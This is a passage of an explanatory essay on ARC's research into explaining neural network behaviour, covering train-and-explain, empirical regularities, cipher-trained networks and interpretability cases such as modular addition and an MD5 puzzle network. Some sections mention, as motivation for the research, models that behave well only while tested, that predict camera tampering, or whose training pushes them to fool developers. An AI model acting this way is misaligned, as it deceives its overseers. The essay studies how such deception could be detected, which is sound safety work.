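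In another of their experiments, they generated sequences from an alphabet of eight symbols, using random tables that gave the probability that each symbol follows each other one. The network saw a table with some entries missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, it had to use the entries it was given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The networks' final loss matched what combining both strategies would achieve. The generating program only looked up probabilities in the complete table and had no method for estimating missing entries, so a complete account of how the data arose would have left out part of what the network does.

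### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC wants explanations that someone can find, so it has a version of the matching sampling principle called "train and explain". The main version, which requires estimates as good as sampling for the same computing time, says only that suitable advice exists. In "train and explain", a training algorithm T turns a seed s into weights T(s). An explaining algorithm, here called H, turns the same seed into advice H(s). ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and every T has an H that takes no more than a constant times as long as T, such that

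E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), H(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

This is the main version's accuracy requirement, except that both sides are averaged over random seeds s as well as random contexts c. G must still be mechanistic and take no longer than sampling.

ARC imagines H running in parallel with training, and thinks an explaining algorithm can find an adequate explanation within the same limits on time or memory that apply to training. If H took as long as T, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

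The order of the conditions matters for ciphers because the conjecture lets H depend on T. If the training program contains AES and the key k, H can contain them too. If the program draws k from the seed, H receives the same seed. An explanation that requires k is therefore not a counterexample to the formal statement, even though nobody could find k from the labels. Needing k would still be a problem in practice for someone who had to build H with access only to the table and the training run.

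H thus has the entire recipe from the start, and G receives the finished weights. If H passed the recipe to G, G could at best reconstruct the weights it already has. G needs H to record what training put into the weights, in a form G can use quickly.

ARC has made partial progress on one case, a network with a very wide hidden layer in which the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. The estimator approximates the network by a polynomial and needs large arrays of that polynomial's coefficients. ARC believes an explaining algorithm can learn these arrays alongside training, and when the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples allowed, the arrays fit in the advice. The estimator must then sum an infinite series computed from the arrays. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 ARC was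 still looking for a faster method for less extreme networks.

The broader argument for "train and explain" is an analogy with mathematics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points out that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but is much less confident that they can be found. The analogy is weaker for phenomena that arise from a search, because mathematicians may mostly notice the phenomena they are close to understanding.

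### Obfuscated circuits

A network could also have a mechanism that is easy to use but hard to recognise. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a related problem, where a computation can give the same output for two different reasons. Its hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* < *n* and accepts *n* if *a*^*n* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. All primes pass, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which pass for every *a* because of coincidences among their factors.

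In the comments on the post, Benton pointed out that "being able to distinguish" mechanisms could mean two things. It could mean that an efficient algorithm exists that identifies, for any input, which mechanism the model used. Or it could mean that a general procedure exists that takes any model and produces such an algorithm. For the Fermat test, the algorithm exists, because later primality tests reject numbers like 561. But nobody knows a general procedure that would have derived those tests from the Fermat test.

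Christiano replied that a general procedure isn't plausible if it is given only the finished model, because the model could be an obfuscated circuit, one rewritten to hide how it works. He didn't think this ruled out ARC's plan. He argued that finding the hidden structure is just as easy as finding the obfuscated circuit in the first place, so if gradient descent can do one, it can do the other. He therefore proposed giving the procedure an advice string that must be no harder to learn than the model, though he added that this formulation wasn't exactly right.

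The argument is convincing when someone obfuscates a circuit on purpose. Suppose an engineer builds a network that runs AES and then scrambles it. The full recipe includes the original network, so anyone who has it can see how the scrambled network works and why it succeeds, even if no efficient analysis of the scrambled weights would reveal the mechanism.

Gradient descent provides no such original. It starts with random weights and changes them slightly at each step, and there may never be a stage at which the mechanism is easy to see. Christiano argued in 2022 that a small change to a model needs only a small change to its explanation. His reply covers this case only if that argument also holds for gradient descent, which nobody has proved.

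Primality testing shows how ARC's hope might fail. ARC notes that the stronger tests are somewhat more complicated than the Fermat test, so learning them could be much harder. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable one. To support its hope, ARC would like a way to specify a stronger test that adds fewer parameters than the Fermat test itself contains, for example by marking which parts of it to randomise. In the post, Christiano guessed a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough for ARC's purposes. In his reply to Benton, he said he was still worried that an algorithm might exist without a learner being able to find it.

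By 2026, ARC had noticed a possible link between watching a network train and describing it briefly. Reliably describing the network's structure may require watching it train, and the description may be a list of programs that would create the same network, each with its own limit on computing time. ARC says it does not fully understand this connection. If the idea is right, a good explanation would include something like the training recipe, but the faster programs listed after it would make up most of the explanation's length.

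## Explanations that take the training distribution as given

The training recipe for the cipher network can include everything that shaped the weights, because a short program produces the data. A recipe for a language model has to include a huge collection of human text, and no short program explains why people wrote it. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did. The text did so because Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election, and his victory had political and economic causes. None of those causes is in the weights, so an explanation of the network has to take as given that the two words go together.

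Researchers at ARC use the term "empirical regularity" for a fact about the data that an explanation of the network accepts without explaining, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". An explanation that relies on such facts is a conditional explanation. The experimenter's answer is also a fact about the data, so if ARC may take such facts as given, perhaps the experimenter may take it as given that the labels came from F_k.

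### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt that its plans would work. In 2025 he said the project was likely to fail, mainly because of empirical regularities.

If an explanation can take some facts about the data as given, it is unclear which facts still need explaining. Suppose a model behaves well in tests whenever a prompt asks it to. Someone could call this an empirical regularity too, one that comes from the training data and needs no further explanation. But the same description would fit a model that behaves well only while it is being tested, and ARC wants explanations mainly to detect such models. In 2022 ARC gave a similar example of a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. Saying that faces were common in the training videos would not be enough, because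 the explanation has to distinguish a model that predicts a person in front of the camera from one that predicts that someone will tamper with it.

An explainer can also take too little as given. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory connecting them. An explanation of the model's behaviour has to mention both. By most standards, deriving them from gravity would make the explanation better, but an explainer rewarded for finding that connection might spend its effort rediscovering Newton's theory. ARC hopes that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, but the search for causes that the model never learned has no such limit. The explainer could run out of computation before it reached the parts of the behaviour that might hide deception.

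Matolcsi doubts that explaining only the model's thinking, and not its picture of the world, would avoid this. The two are hard to separate, and a model's thinking, like human psychology, may itself be full of habits that the model cannot explain. ARC has suggested that an explanation should contain as much about the outside world as the model has learned. But if a model solves problems by running Python code or searching the web, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter and the web. Matolcsi never understood how an explanation limited to what the model has learned could show why it actually succeeds, rather than only why it predicts that it will.

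The cipher network is an extreme version of the example of the apples and the Moon. F_k and its key would replace 65,536 separate labels with 2,128 bits, a far greater simplification than using gravity to explain two facts. But a network that has memorised the table never learned the key, and an explainer might have to try 2^128 possibilities to find it.

### ARC's reply

In 2026 a researcher newly back at ARC replied to Matolcsi. This was most likely Christiano, who returned as executive director that year. The researcher explained that in 2025 ARC still expected to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. That was worrying, because anyone who accepts the queen's value this way has little reason to demand an explanation for "the model tells the truth".

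ARC has since dropped this idea and now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, the rules of chess and the programs of two players determine how much losing a queen reduces one player's chance of winning. If the answer is 96.2%, ARC wants to deduce it from the rules and programs, more accurately than it could by playing out a batch of games. An explainer may take facts as given only when the data come from an unknown distribution. It would learn those facts from the data and derive the network's behaviour from them mechanistically.

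This alone does not exclude "the model behaves nicely", because someone could restate it as the claim that the inputs come from a process that draws them at random and discards any on which the model would misbehave. The researcher replies that ARC prefers simpler assumptions, and this one is about as complicated as the model itself, since the filter has to contain the model. No Bayesian or machine-learning system would adopt it. By contrast, the model needs only a tiny set of its parameters to represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". ARC hopes to derive the model's performance from a very large collection of such simple facts.

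ARC has not published a calculation of how strong this preference for simplicity is, but the running example allows a rough one. Suppose a network memorised 50,000 rows and gets half of the other 15,536 right, so it gets 7,768 rows wrong. Someone might explain a perfect test score by assuming that the test inputs never include those rows. Listing them takes about 34,400 bits. Each right answer is 1.13 times as likely under this assumption as it would be if all rows were equally common, which gives 0.18 bits of evidence. It would take about 189,000 right answers in a row to justify the longer assumption. If all rows really are equally common, the network will typically make a mistake within the first ten or so. If it did get through 189,000 inputs without a mistake, something probably would be filtering them, so the preference for simplicity seems to give the right result in both cases.

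Sometimes an explainer has to take the training labels as given. If someone draws a function f at random and trains a network on pairs (x, f(x)), the researcher says, there is no shorter explanation of why the label of x is f(x). The researcher expects potentially dangerous models to be different, because they do a lot of internal work, such as planning, remembering and drawing inferences. Much of their behaviour would follow from that work, and the facts an explainer has to assume about the data should be much simpler than the model.

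ARC wants the explainer to assume roughly the same facts about the world that the model has learned. The explainer would learn these facts as the model does, by gradient descent on a prediction loss, until they were sufficient to predict how well the model performs. If the model never connected the apples with the Moon, the explainer could then assume both facts and leave gravity out. Similarly, ARC wants the advice it would give its estimators to include each new fact the model learns during training, whether about refrigerants or a rule of thumb for playing Go.

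This is a reasonable answer to Matolcsi, but it is still a plan. The researcher admits that someone must still decide which facts about the data are worth learning, and that the problem is not ARC's main focus. Another ARC researcher, who had hoped to postpone empirical regularities, conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid them, because any model worth worrying about will have trained on real data. Wu and colleagues say a key challenge for future work is handling input distributions that an estimator can only sample from. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano includes separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals. He gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

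### Why the data get easier treatment than the model

ARC allows its estimators to generalise from samples of the data, but forbids them to assume that a network's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. ARC defends this apparent inconsistency by pointing out that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so someone has to count. The important difference, according to ARC, is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the parameters of nature in this way. An explainer can therefore safely treat the source of the data as a black box, but has to examine the model's internals.

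ARC's simplest example is a network f whose input x follows a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The explainer estimates the centre from T samples of x, then calculates the average of f over that bell curve without running any samples through f. ARC says that the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as in ordinary sampling, but is smaller. For instance, suppose f(x) = x² and x has a variance of 1 and a true centre of 1. Averaging the squares of the samples gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating the centre as the samples' mean, m, and calculating m² + 1 gives about 4/T.

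Cipher data fit this scheme badly. The key is an unknown parameter, like the centre of the bell curve, but finding it requires breaking the cipher, whereas the centre can be estimated by averaging the samples. ARC requires some prior over the possible data distributions. A prior that includes AES with every possible key is easy to write down, but it is useless to anyone who can't search through the keys.

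ARC's reason for trusting nature is also weaker when a cipher generates the labels. A cipher's designers make its output look random to anyone who only observes it, so an explainer that treats the source as a black box will conclude that the labels are random. ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data to influence the model. The experimenter means no harm, but has in effect chosen a data source whose structure is deliberately hidden.

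This should matter little for an ordinary trained network. Gradient descent had only the same labels, and no efficient learner can extract the function from them, so the explainer misses nothing that the network learned. But if an engineer wrote the key into the weights by hand, someone who studied only the data would expect the network to do no better than chance on new rows, when it would in fact label them all correctly.

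### The same labels with and without the key

Under ARC's rule, computational facts need an explanation, but an explainer may assume facts about an unknown distribution. The rule does not cover labels that are computational facts for some people and facts about an unknown distribution for others. The rest of this analysis applies the rule to F_k, which ARC has not done.

Suppose two investigators receive the same memorising network and the same table, but only one has the cipher key. The key explains the data, so for the investigator who has it, the claim that the network gets every row right is purely mathematical. Matolcsi says ARC studied small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, partly because such tasks involve no empirical regularities. For the investigator with the key, the cipher network is now the same kind of case, so ARC's rule requires explaining everything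 without assuming anything.

The other investigator has a table of labels that looks like coin flips. This person cannot feasibly distinguish it from the researcher's example of a random function, so the labels count as brute facts, and the investigator may take all 65,536 of them as given.

Finzi and colleagues measure the difference with conditional versions of their measures, which apply to an observer who already has some other data, such as the key. Without the key, an efficient observer finds almost no structure to learn in the table and gains nothing from including the definition of AES in its program. With the key, the table no longer looks random, and the best program may be as long as 2,000 bits because the definition is now worth including.

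The key thus changes what the investigators have to explain about the labels much more than what they have to explain about the network. The investigator with the key has to show that the bit the network gives for input 40,000 equals the first bit of that input's encryption. The two bits match because the experimenter computed the label with AES and training then stored it. Neither the weights nor the cipher contains a reason for the match. The explanation therefore has two steps, one from the cipher to the label and one from the label to the weights. The first is a routine calculation that does not involve the network, and the second is exactly what the investigator without the key has to explain.

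The cipher also shows that a Bayesian and a machine-learning system can favour different hypotheses, although the researcher's reply treats their preferences together. A Bayesian with unlimited computing time, who gives a hypothesis of b bits a prior probability of 2^−b, would favour F_k over coin flips by a factor of about 2^63,408 after seeing the table, but a machine-learning system would never find F_k. The advice to prefer simple assumptions therefore has different consequences depending on whether "simple" means short or easy to learn. ARC wants the explainer to assume roughly what the model has learned, so "easy to learn" seems closer to its purpose.

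### What to assume about the cipher's labels

The explainer could assume only the list of training inputs and labels, and would then have to explain how the weights reproduce it. Anyone with the training data already has this list, so there is no need to search for it. This assumption suits a memorising network well. If the network trained on 50,000 rows, the explainer has no reason to expect better than chance performance on the other 15,536, and the network does perform at chance on them.

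The same assumption fails for a network that an engineer built to run AES. An explainer with the labels of only 50,000 rows will be surprised by each of the 15,536 right answers on the rest. A list of all the labels would not help much, because each row's match with the network would still look like a separate coincidence. But an explainer that could read the weights would find the steps of AES and the key, which it can't get from the data. It could then check that the cipher's output matches the labels and replace the list with the short assumption that the labels come from F_k. If the engineer has obfuscated the weights, the explainer may not be able to get the key from them either.

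Alternatively, the explainer could assume that the labels come from AES with some unknown key. This is a strong assumption in principle, because only one key fits the table, but in practice it leaves every label as unpredictable as before. The explainer still needs the full list and has to explain how the weights reproduce it. The assumption justifies predicting that training on some of the rows will not help with the others, but so would assuming any other secure cipher. An explainer with only the training data also could not discover that the cipher was AES, because the labels look random.

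For a weak function, leaving out the key can be the best choice, as with the transformers that learned to predict linear congruential generators. An explanation of their success should assume that every sequence follows the generators' rule for some multiplier a and increment c, then explain how the network works out what it needs from the numbers it is given. It should not assume particular values of a and c, because the network has to handle new ones each time. Gradient descent extracted enough of the rule from the training data for the network to use it, so an explainer could plausibly find it there too.

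Finally, the explainer could assume both the function and its key, which together determine every label. An explainer with only the training data could not find the key, so someone has to supply it, perhaps as part of the training program. The explainer then needs to assume nothing more about the data, but still has to explain all of the network's behaviour, from how it stores or computes the labels to why it gets them right.

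Supplying the key shortens the assumption, but for the memorising network it also takes the explanation further from what the network learned. The network has stored labels, so the matching assumption is the list of labels. Replacing that list with F_k is like replacing the apples and the Moon with gravity. It gives a true and deeper account of the facts, but F_k plays no part in how the network works.

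### Whether conditioning rescues the answer

The experimenter can fairly say that ARC also starts from unexplained facts about the data. But for ARC these facts are only the first part of an explanation. "Obama" follows "Barack" in the training text, and GPT-2 has learned this, but it still takes an account of the weights to explain how the network recognises the first word and produces the second. In the same way, "the labels came from F_k" can serve as a premise, and the experimenter would have to add an account of how the weights come to agree with those labels. (Whether every premise of this kind merely postpones the question is a separate problem.)

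Whether an explanation needs the premise that the labels come from F_k depends on the network. If the weights carry out AES with the key k, an investigator can derive from them that the network computes F_k. Combined with the premise, this implies that the network will be right on every row, including untested rows. Without the premise, the investigator would know what the network computes but not why its answers count as correct. If the network has memorised the table, the premise is unnecessary, because the list of labels supports the same account of the weights.

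In both cases, naming the function also identifies which labels the explanation is about. Suppose the experimenter relabels the table using a new key and tests the old network again. The network's accuracy will fall from 100% to about 50%, although its weights are unchanged. The explanation of its success no longer applies, because the premise about the labels is now false. An account of the mechanism would still be correct, since the network still gives the same output for each input.

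## Networks whose generating function is known exactly

The cipher network is imaginary, but researchers have analyzed several real networks while knowing exactly which function produced the training data. Naming the function helped a great deal with some of these networks and very little with others, so the name isn't always enough to explain the mechanism.

### Finding the second-largest number

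ARC trained the AlgZoo networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, on tasks that can be stated in one sentence. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the right answer is "first".

These networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the list one number at a time and keep a running record, called the hidden state, in a few units. At each step the network computes

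h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh·h_t + W_hi·x_t)

where x_t is the next number, h_t is the hidden state, and W_hh and W_hi are weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden state into a score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

The smallest network that ARC analysed in this family has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, an error rate that nobody could predict from the function. ARC derived the network's success and its error rate from the weights. The difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the answer is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, and they match only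 to about one part in 2^11. The mismatch produces wrong answers in a thin wedge of inputs, about 1/(2π × 2^11) of the total, or one in 13,000.

Under surprise accounting, the explanation takes about 40 bits and leaves almost no surprise. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take about 22. ARC thinks about 40 bits of optimisation plausibly went into selecting the network, so it considers the network fully understood.

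A network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let one check cover several cases, and estimated the network's accuracy about as efficiently as sampling would. ARC believes, though with less confidence, that it more or less fully understands this network.

The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3% of the time. Each list involves 160 decisions about whether a unit is on or off, which creates too many cases to check one by one. ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden state. One unit holds roughly the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. A third holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number, and two more hold similar gaps for the maximum with the second-latest or third-latest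 number left out. These quantities are useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99% of the time. Knowing the function thus helped ARC build a more accurate network than the trained one. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in its own design, so the design didn't show how the trained network computes the maxima. ARC had not explained 11 of the trained network's units, most of which have many connections, and its account of the others relies on approximations that introduce errors it has not dealt with.

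ARC published the network in January 2026 with a challenge to estimate its accuracy from the weights as closely as sampling does in the same computing time. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough. One comment, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, describes four of the units with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fits the units' values closely (R² = 0.992), but the commenter called the explanation far from complete and had not worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

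Martin Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. When asked to use this to estimate the accuracy, Keane replied that he was getting close. ARC later succeeded with random-weight networks, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, and left trained networks as the next step.

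The function gives the right answer for every list, and this network gives the same answer for 95.3% of them. Knowing the function doesn't show which lists the network gets wrong.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo 59 wraps around to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The full table has 3,481 rows, and small transformers can learn to complete it perfectly from part of the data. Researchers have still spent several years working out and disputing how the transformers do it.

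Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a trained transformer places the numbers on a circle. It represents the number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far around the circle each step goes. In their account, which others have named the clock algorithm, the network then adds the two angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points according to the school formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which gives the point at angle w(a + b). Each candidate answer c receives the score

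cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described another algorithm, in transformers that give every input the same attention. The pizza algorithm also starts with points on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. It does this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The score is now

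|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. The networks use several circles with different frequencies, which compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

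Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. The first compares how the output responds to a small change in the representation of a with how it responds to one in the representation of b. In averaging, both changes have the same effect, whereas in multiplication the effect of changing one representation depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, a typical pizza network scored 99% and a typical clock network 33%. The second measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, as expected if only the pizza network's scores depend strongly on the difference.

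Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention ranging from uniform to ordinary learned attention. Networks nearer the uniform end learned the pizza algorithm and those nearer the other end learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks became wider. All the networks in this comparison scored 100% on the validation data. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers used circles at all, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged numbers along lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Naming the function, addition modulo 59, does not distinguish between any of these networks.

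*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in Zhong and colleagues' account of the pizza algorithm. They had checked one step, the doubling of the angle, by running every input through that part of the network. This confirmed what the step did but didn't show how the weights implemented it.

### Whether the two algorithms really differ

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each unit responds to one frequency and becomes active only when the answer lies in a certain part of that frequency's circle. One frequency leaves many possible answers, but combining several leaves only the correct one. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that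 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

Unlike a description of the function alone, this theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for transformers and for simpler networks with trainable representations of the inputs. But the number also depends on the architecture, since networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representations learn every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59).

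Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and examined all the units with the same frequency together. The inputs to these units filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm implies, in networks with learned attention as well as uniform attention. If the networks had already added the angles, the inputs would have lain on a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. They also downloaded the original clock network and found a disc there. A fourth architecture, which receives the two representations side by side instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so they conclude that all four architectures use the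 same family of representations.

This is strong evidence that clocks and pizzas are not completely separate, but some differences remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few units in the networks with learned attention respond to the combined angle, as in a clock. The measurements from 2023 don't always distinguish the two types of network, but the averages for each type still differ clearly. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Estimating when a network will fail might require details that a more abstract description leaves out.

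### Predicting the circles from the data

Several papers from 2026 try to explain why training produces these circles, which brings them closer to deriving a mechanism from the function. They start from a symmetry in the function, which is that adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the answer unchanged. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this symmetry carries over to the training-data statistics that drive early changes to the weights. Those statistics act like shifts around a circle, and a shift changes a wave's position but not its frequency. Waves of different frequencies therefore grow almost independently during training, which explains why each unit tends to specialise in a few waves and why its input and output weights have matching frequencies.

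*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the approach to other operations with similar symmetries, such as adding pairs of numbers in which the first number wraps around at 3 and the second at 5. The trained units again specialise in waves, and each output wave's position is the sum of the two input waves' positions.

The weights depend partly on chance, even when the function is fixed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training as a lottery among frequencies. In this theory, a frequency's chances depend on how strong it is in the random starting weights and how well its waves line up there, so the seed affects which circles appear. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, under several versions of the training procedure, a network with a single unit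 need not settle on one frequency. That unit still contains waves, but they need not take the tidy form that researchers usually see in larger networks.

Modular addition is the best example of predicting a network's mechanism from the name of its function, but the prediction also requires the architecture and a theory of training. Researchers developed that theory after they had found circles by examining trained networks, so they did not discover the circles from the function's name alone.

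### Inside the networks that predict random-number generators

Linear congruential generators have an equally simple formula. They multiply the last number by a, add c and keep the remainder modulo m. Tao and colleagues looked inside their transformers to see how the models predict such sequences.

When m is a power of two, the binary digits repeat at regular intervals, which allows a shortcut. The lowest three digits, for example, repeat every 8 steps, so the next number has the same lowest three digits as the number 8 steps before it. The higher digits also become simpler, because each repeats eight times sooner in a sequence made of every eighth number.

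The one-layer transformer uses this shortcut. The strongest pattern in its representation of the numbers separates odd from even, and the next two sort them by their remainder modulo 4. To predict the number at position t, the attention head draws mostly on the number 2^k steps earlier, where 2^k is the largest power of two that fits in the sequence so far. It draws less strongly on the number 2^(k−1) steps earlier, and weakly on several others. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but the strongest connection, the network could still copy the lowest k digits but not predict the higher ones. Keeping the two strongest connections improved the copying but did not restore the higher digits, so the network needs the weak connections to predict those.

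The later part of the network combines this information. Each active unit supports a regularly spaced set of possible answers, and the sets overlap at the correct answer.

A network that must also handle new moduli has an extra problem, because the useful digits depend on the modulus m. Tao and colleagues found attention heads that sort numbers by their remainders for different prime factors. Removing the head that handles the factor 7 destroyed the network's ability to predict base-7 digits when m was 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7². Another head estimates m by picking out the largest number so far. When they inserted this head's output for a sequence with modulus 1,024 while the network was processing a sequence with modulus 2,048, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. They could not fully explain how this network computes the higher digits.

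The formula predicts only part of this. It implies the digit periods, which explain both the look-back distances and the network's jumps in accuracy at powers of two. But a solver could also use the formula to calculate a and c directly, so researchers had to look at the attention weights to learn which method the network used.

There is less evidence for more complicated functions, such as the permuted generators, which scramble the state before output. One variant ends by rotating the output's eight bits, so that bits pushed off one end return at the other. Tao and Barkeshli found that the trained network groups the 256 possible outputs into 18 clusters according to how many zeros they contain and how these are arranged in runs. Rotation changes neither property if a run can continue from the last bit to the first. For example, 01011111 and 10111110 belong to the same cluster. The generator's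 definition makes this grouping easy to understand once it has been found. The same grouping appears at larger moduli, which helps explain why a network trained on a generator with a small modulus learns one with a large modulus faster.

The clusters in the first layer explain little of how the network computes its predictions. Accuracy again jumps at powers of two, so some periodic pattern must survive the scrambling, but Tao and Barkeshli haven't identified it. They say nobody has yet fully explained how the network makes its predictions, even though they know every step of the generator.

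### A network built to compute a hash

In the last case, unlike in the earlier ones, people started with the weights and had to identify the function. The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle, giving all its weights but not saying what it computed. The network returned 0 for almost every text that people typed in. The firm's staff designed the weights by hand, so the case is evidence about how to analyse a network but not about what gradient descent produces.

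Jane Street tells the story of one solver, a university student called Alex. He saw at once that every weight was a whole number, which meant that nobody had trained the network. The last two layers compared 16 bytes computed from the input with 16 fixed bytes stored in the network. For each computed byte v and stored byte x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The network returned 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. Alex now knew what would count as success, but not what the roughly 2,500 layers of weights did to the text.

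He first tried to avoid the question by translating the network into a system of constraints and using a solver to look for an input that gave 1. Merging the many units that only passed a value along reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. A different type of solver reduced a later version from 200,000 variables to 20,000 and then got stuck.

Alex then reasoned that a puzzle designer would choose a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which fitted a computation made of repeated blocks. He entered texts into the network, computed several common hashes of each text with separate programs, and compared them with the values in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5, an older hash function with a 16-byte output, matched.

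Knowing the function's name helped Alex explain much of the network, but only because he had already analysed the final layers and noticed the repeated blocks. He could now say that the whole network checked whether the MD5 hash of a text equalled the stored bytes. To interpret the interior, he ran a standard implementation of MD5, recorded the successive values of each variable, and searched the network's blocks for units with the same values. He matched ranges of units to the algorithm's variables, and other units to intermediate steps.

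The network computes MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters, which the match between outputs had not revealed. Alex traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in bits. A length of 384 should occupy two bytes, as 128 and 1, but the network put all of 384 in the first byte. The designers had neither intended this nor known about it, so even they would have given a partly false answer if asked what the network computed. Knowing the function's name helped Alex find the fault, because he could compare each step with the correct algorithm, but he still had to trace the weights to locate it.

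Finding the bug took two days and did not solve the puzzle. Once Alex had identified MD5 and the stored bytes, he only had to guess the text, which was two English words. He found them by trying combinations from a large enough word list.

MD5 relies heavily on addition modulo 2^32, the same kind of operation that the transformers learned modulo 59. Jane Street's designers built the addition from logic gates that carry digits, in about 20 layers, while the transformers used sine and cosine waves to represent numbers as points on circles. To predict which method a network uses for modular addition, someone would also need to know whether people or gradient descent set its weights.

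### Why the name helps more in some cases

One plausible reason for the differences is that some functions have regularities that training turns into visible structure. The symmetry of modular addition leads to waves, the digit periods of a congruential generator lead to look-back distances, and a final rotation leads to clusters. Someone who knows the function can work out these regularities in advance and look for them in the weights.

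Finding the second-largest number also has a symmetry, since shuffling the list only changes where that number is. But a recurrent network reads the numbers one after another and must store what it needs in 16 units, so it cannot easily treat all positions alike. It instead uses an approximate method adapted to these limits. Because ARC knew the function, it could look for leave-one-out maxima, and it found some. Knowing the function did not help identify the approximations that determine which answers are wrong.

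A secure cipher is the extreme case, because training can find no regularity in its outputs. If a network had memorised examples of AES, knowing the cipher's name would mislead an investigator into searching the network for the rounds of AES, as Alex searched for the variables of MD5.

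## Whether citing the function only moves the mystery

Knowing the function has helped people analyse some networks, but a sceptic can object that it never explains a network, because it only replaces one puzzle with another. The objection has five steps:

1. The network's weights are puzzling.
2. The experimenter explains them by referring to the function F_k.
3. Either F_k is as puzzling as the weights, or the link between F_k and the weights is.
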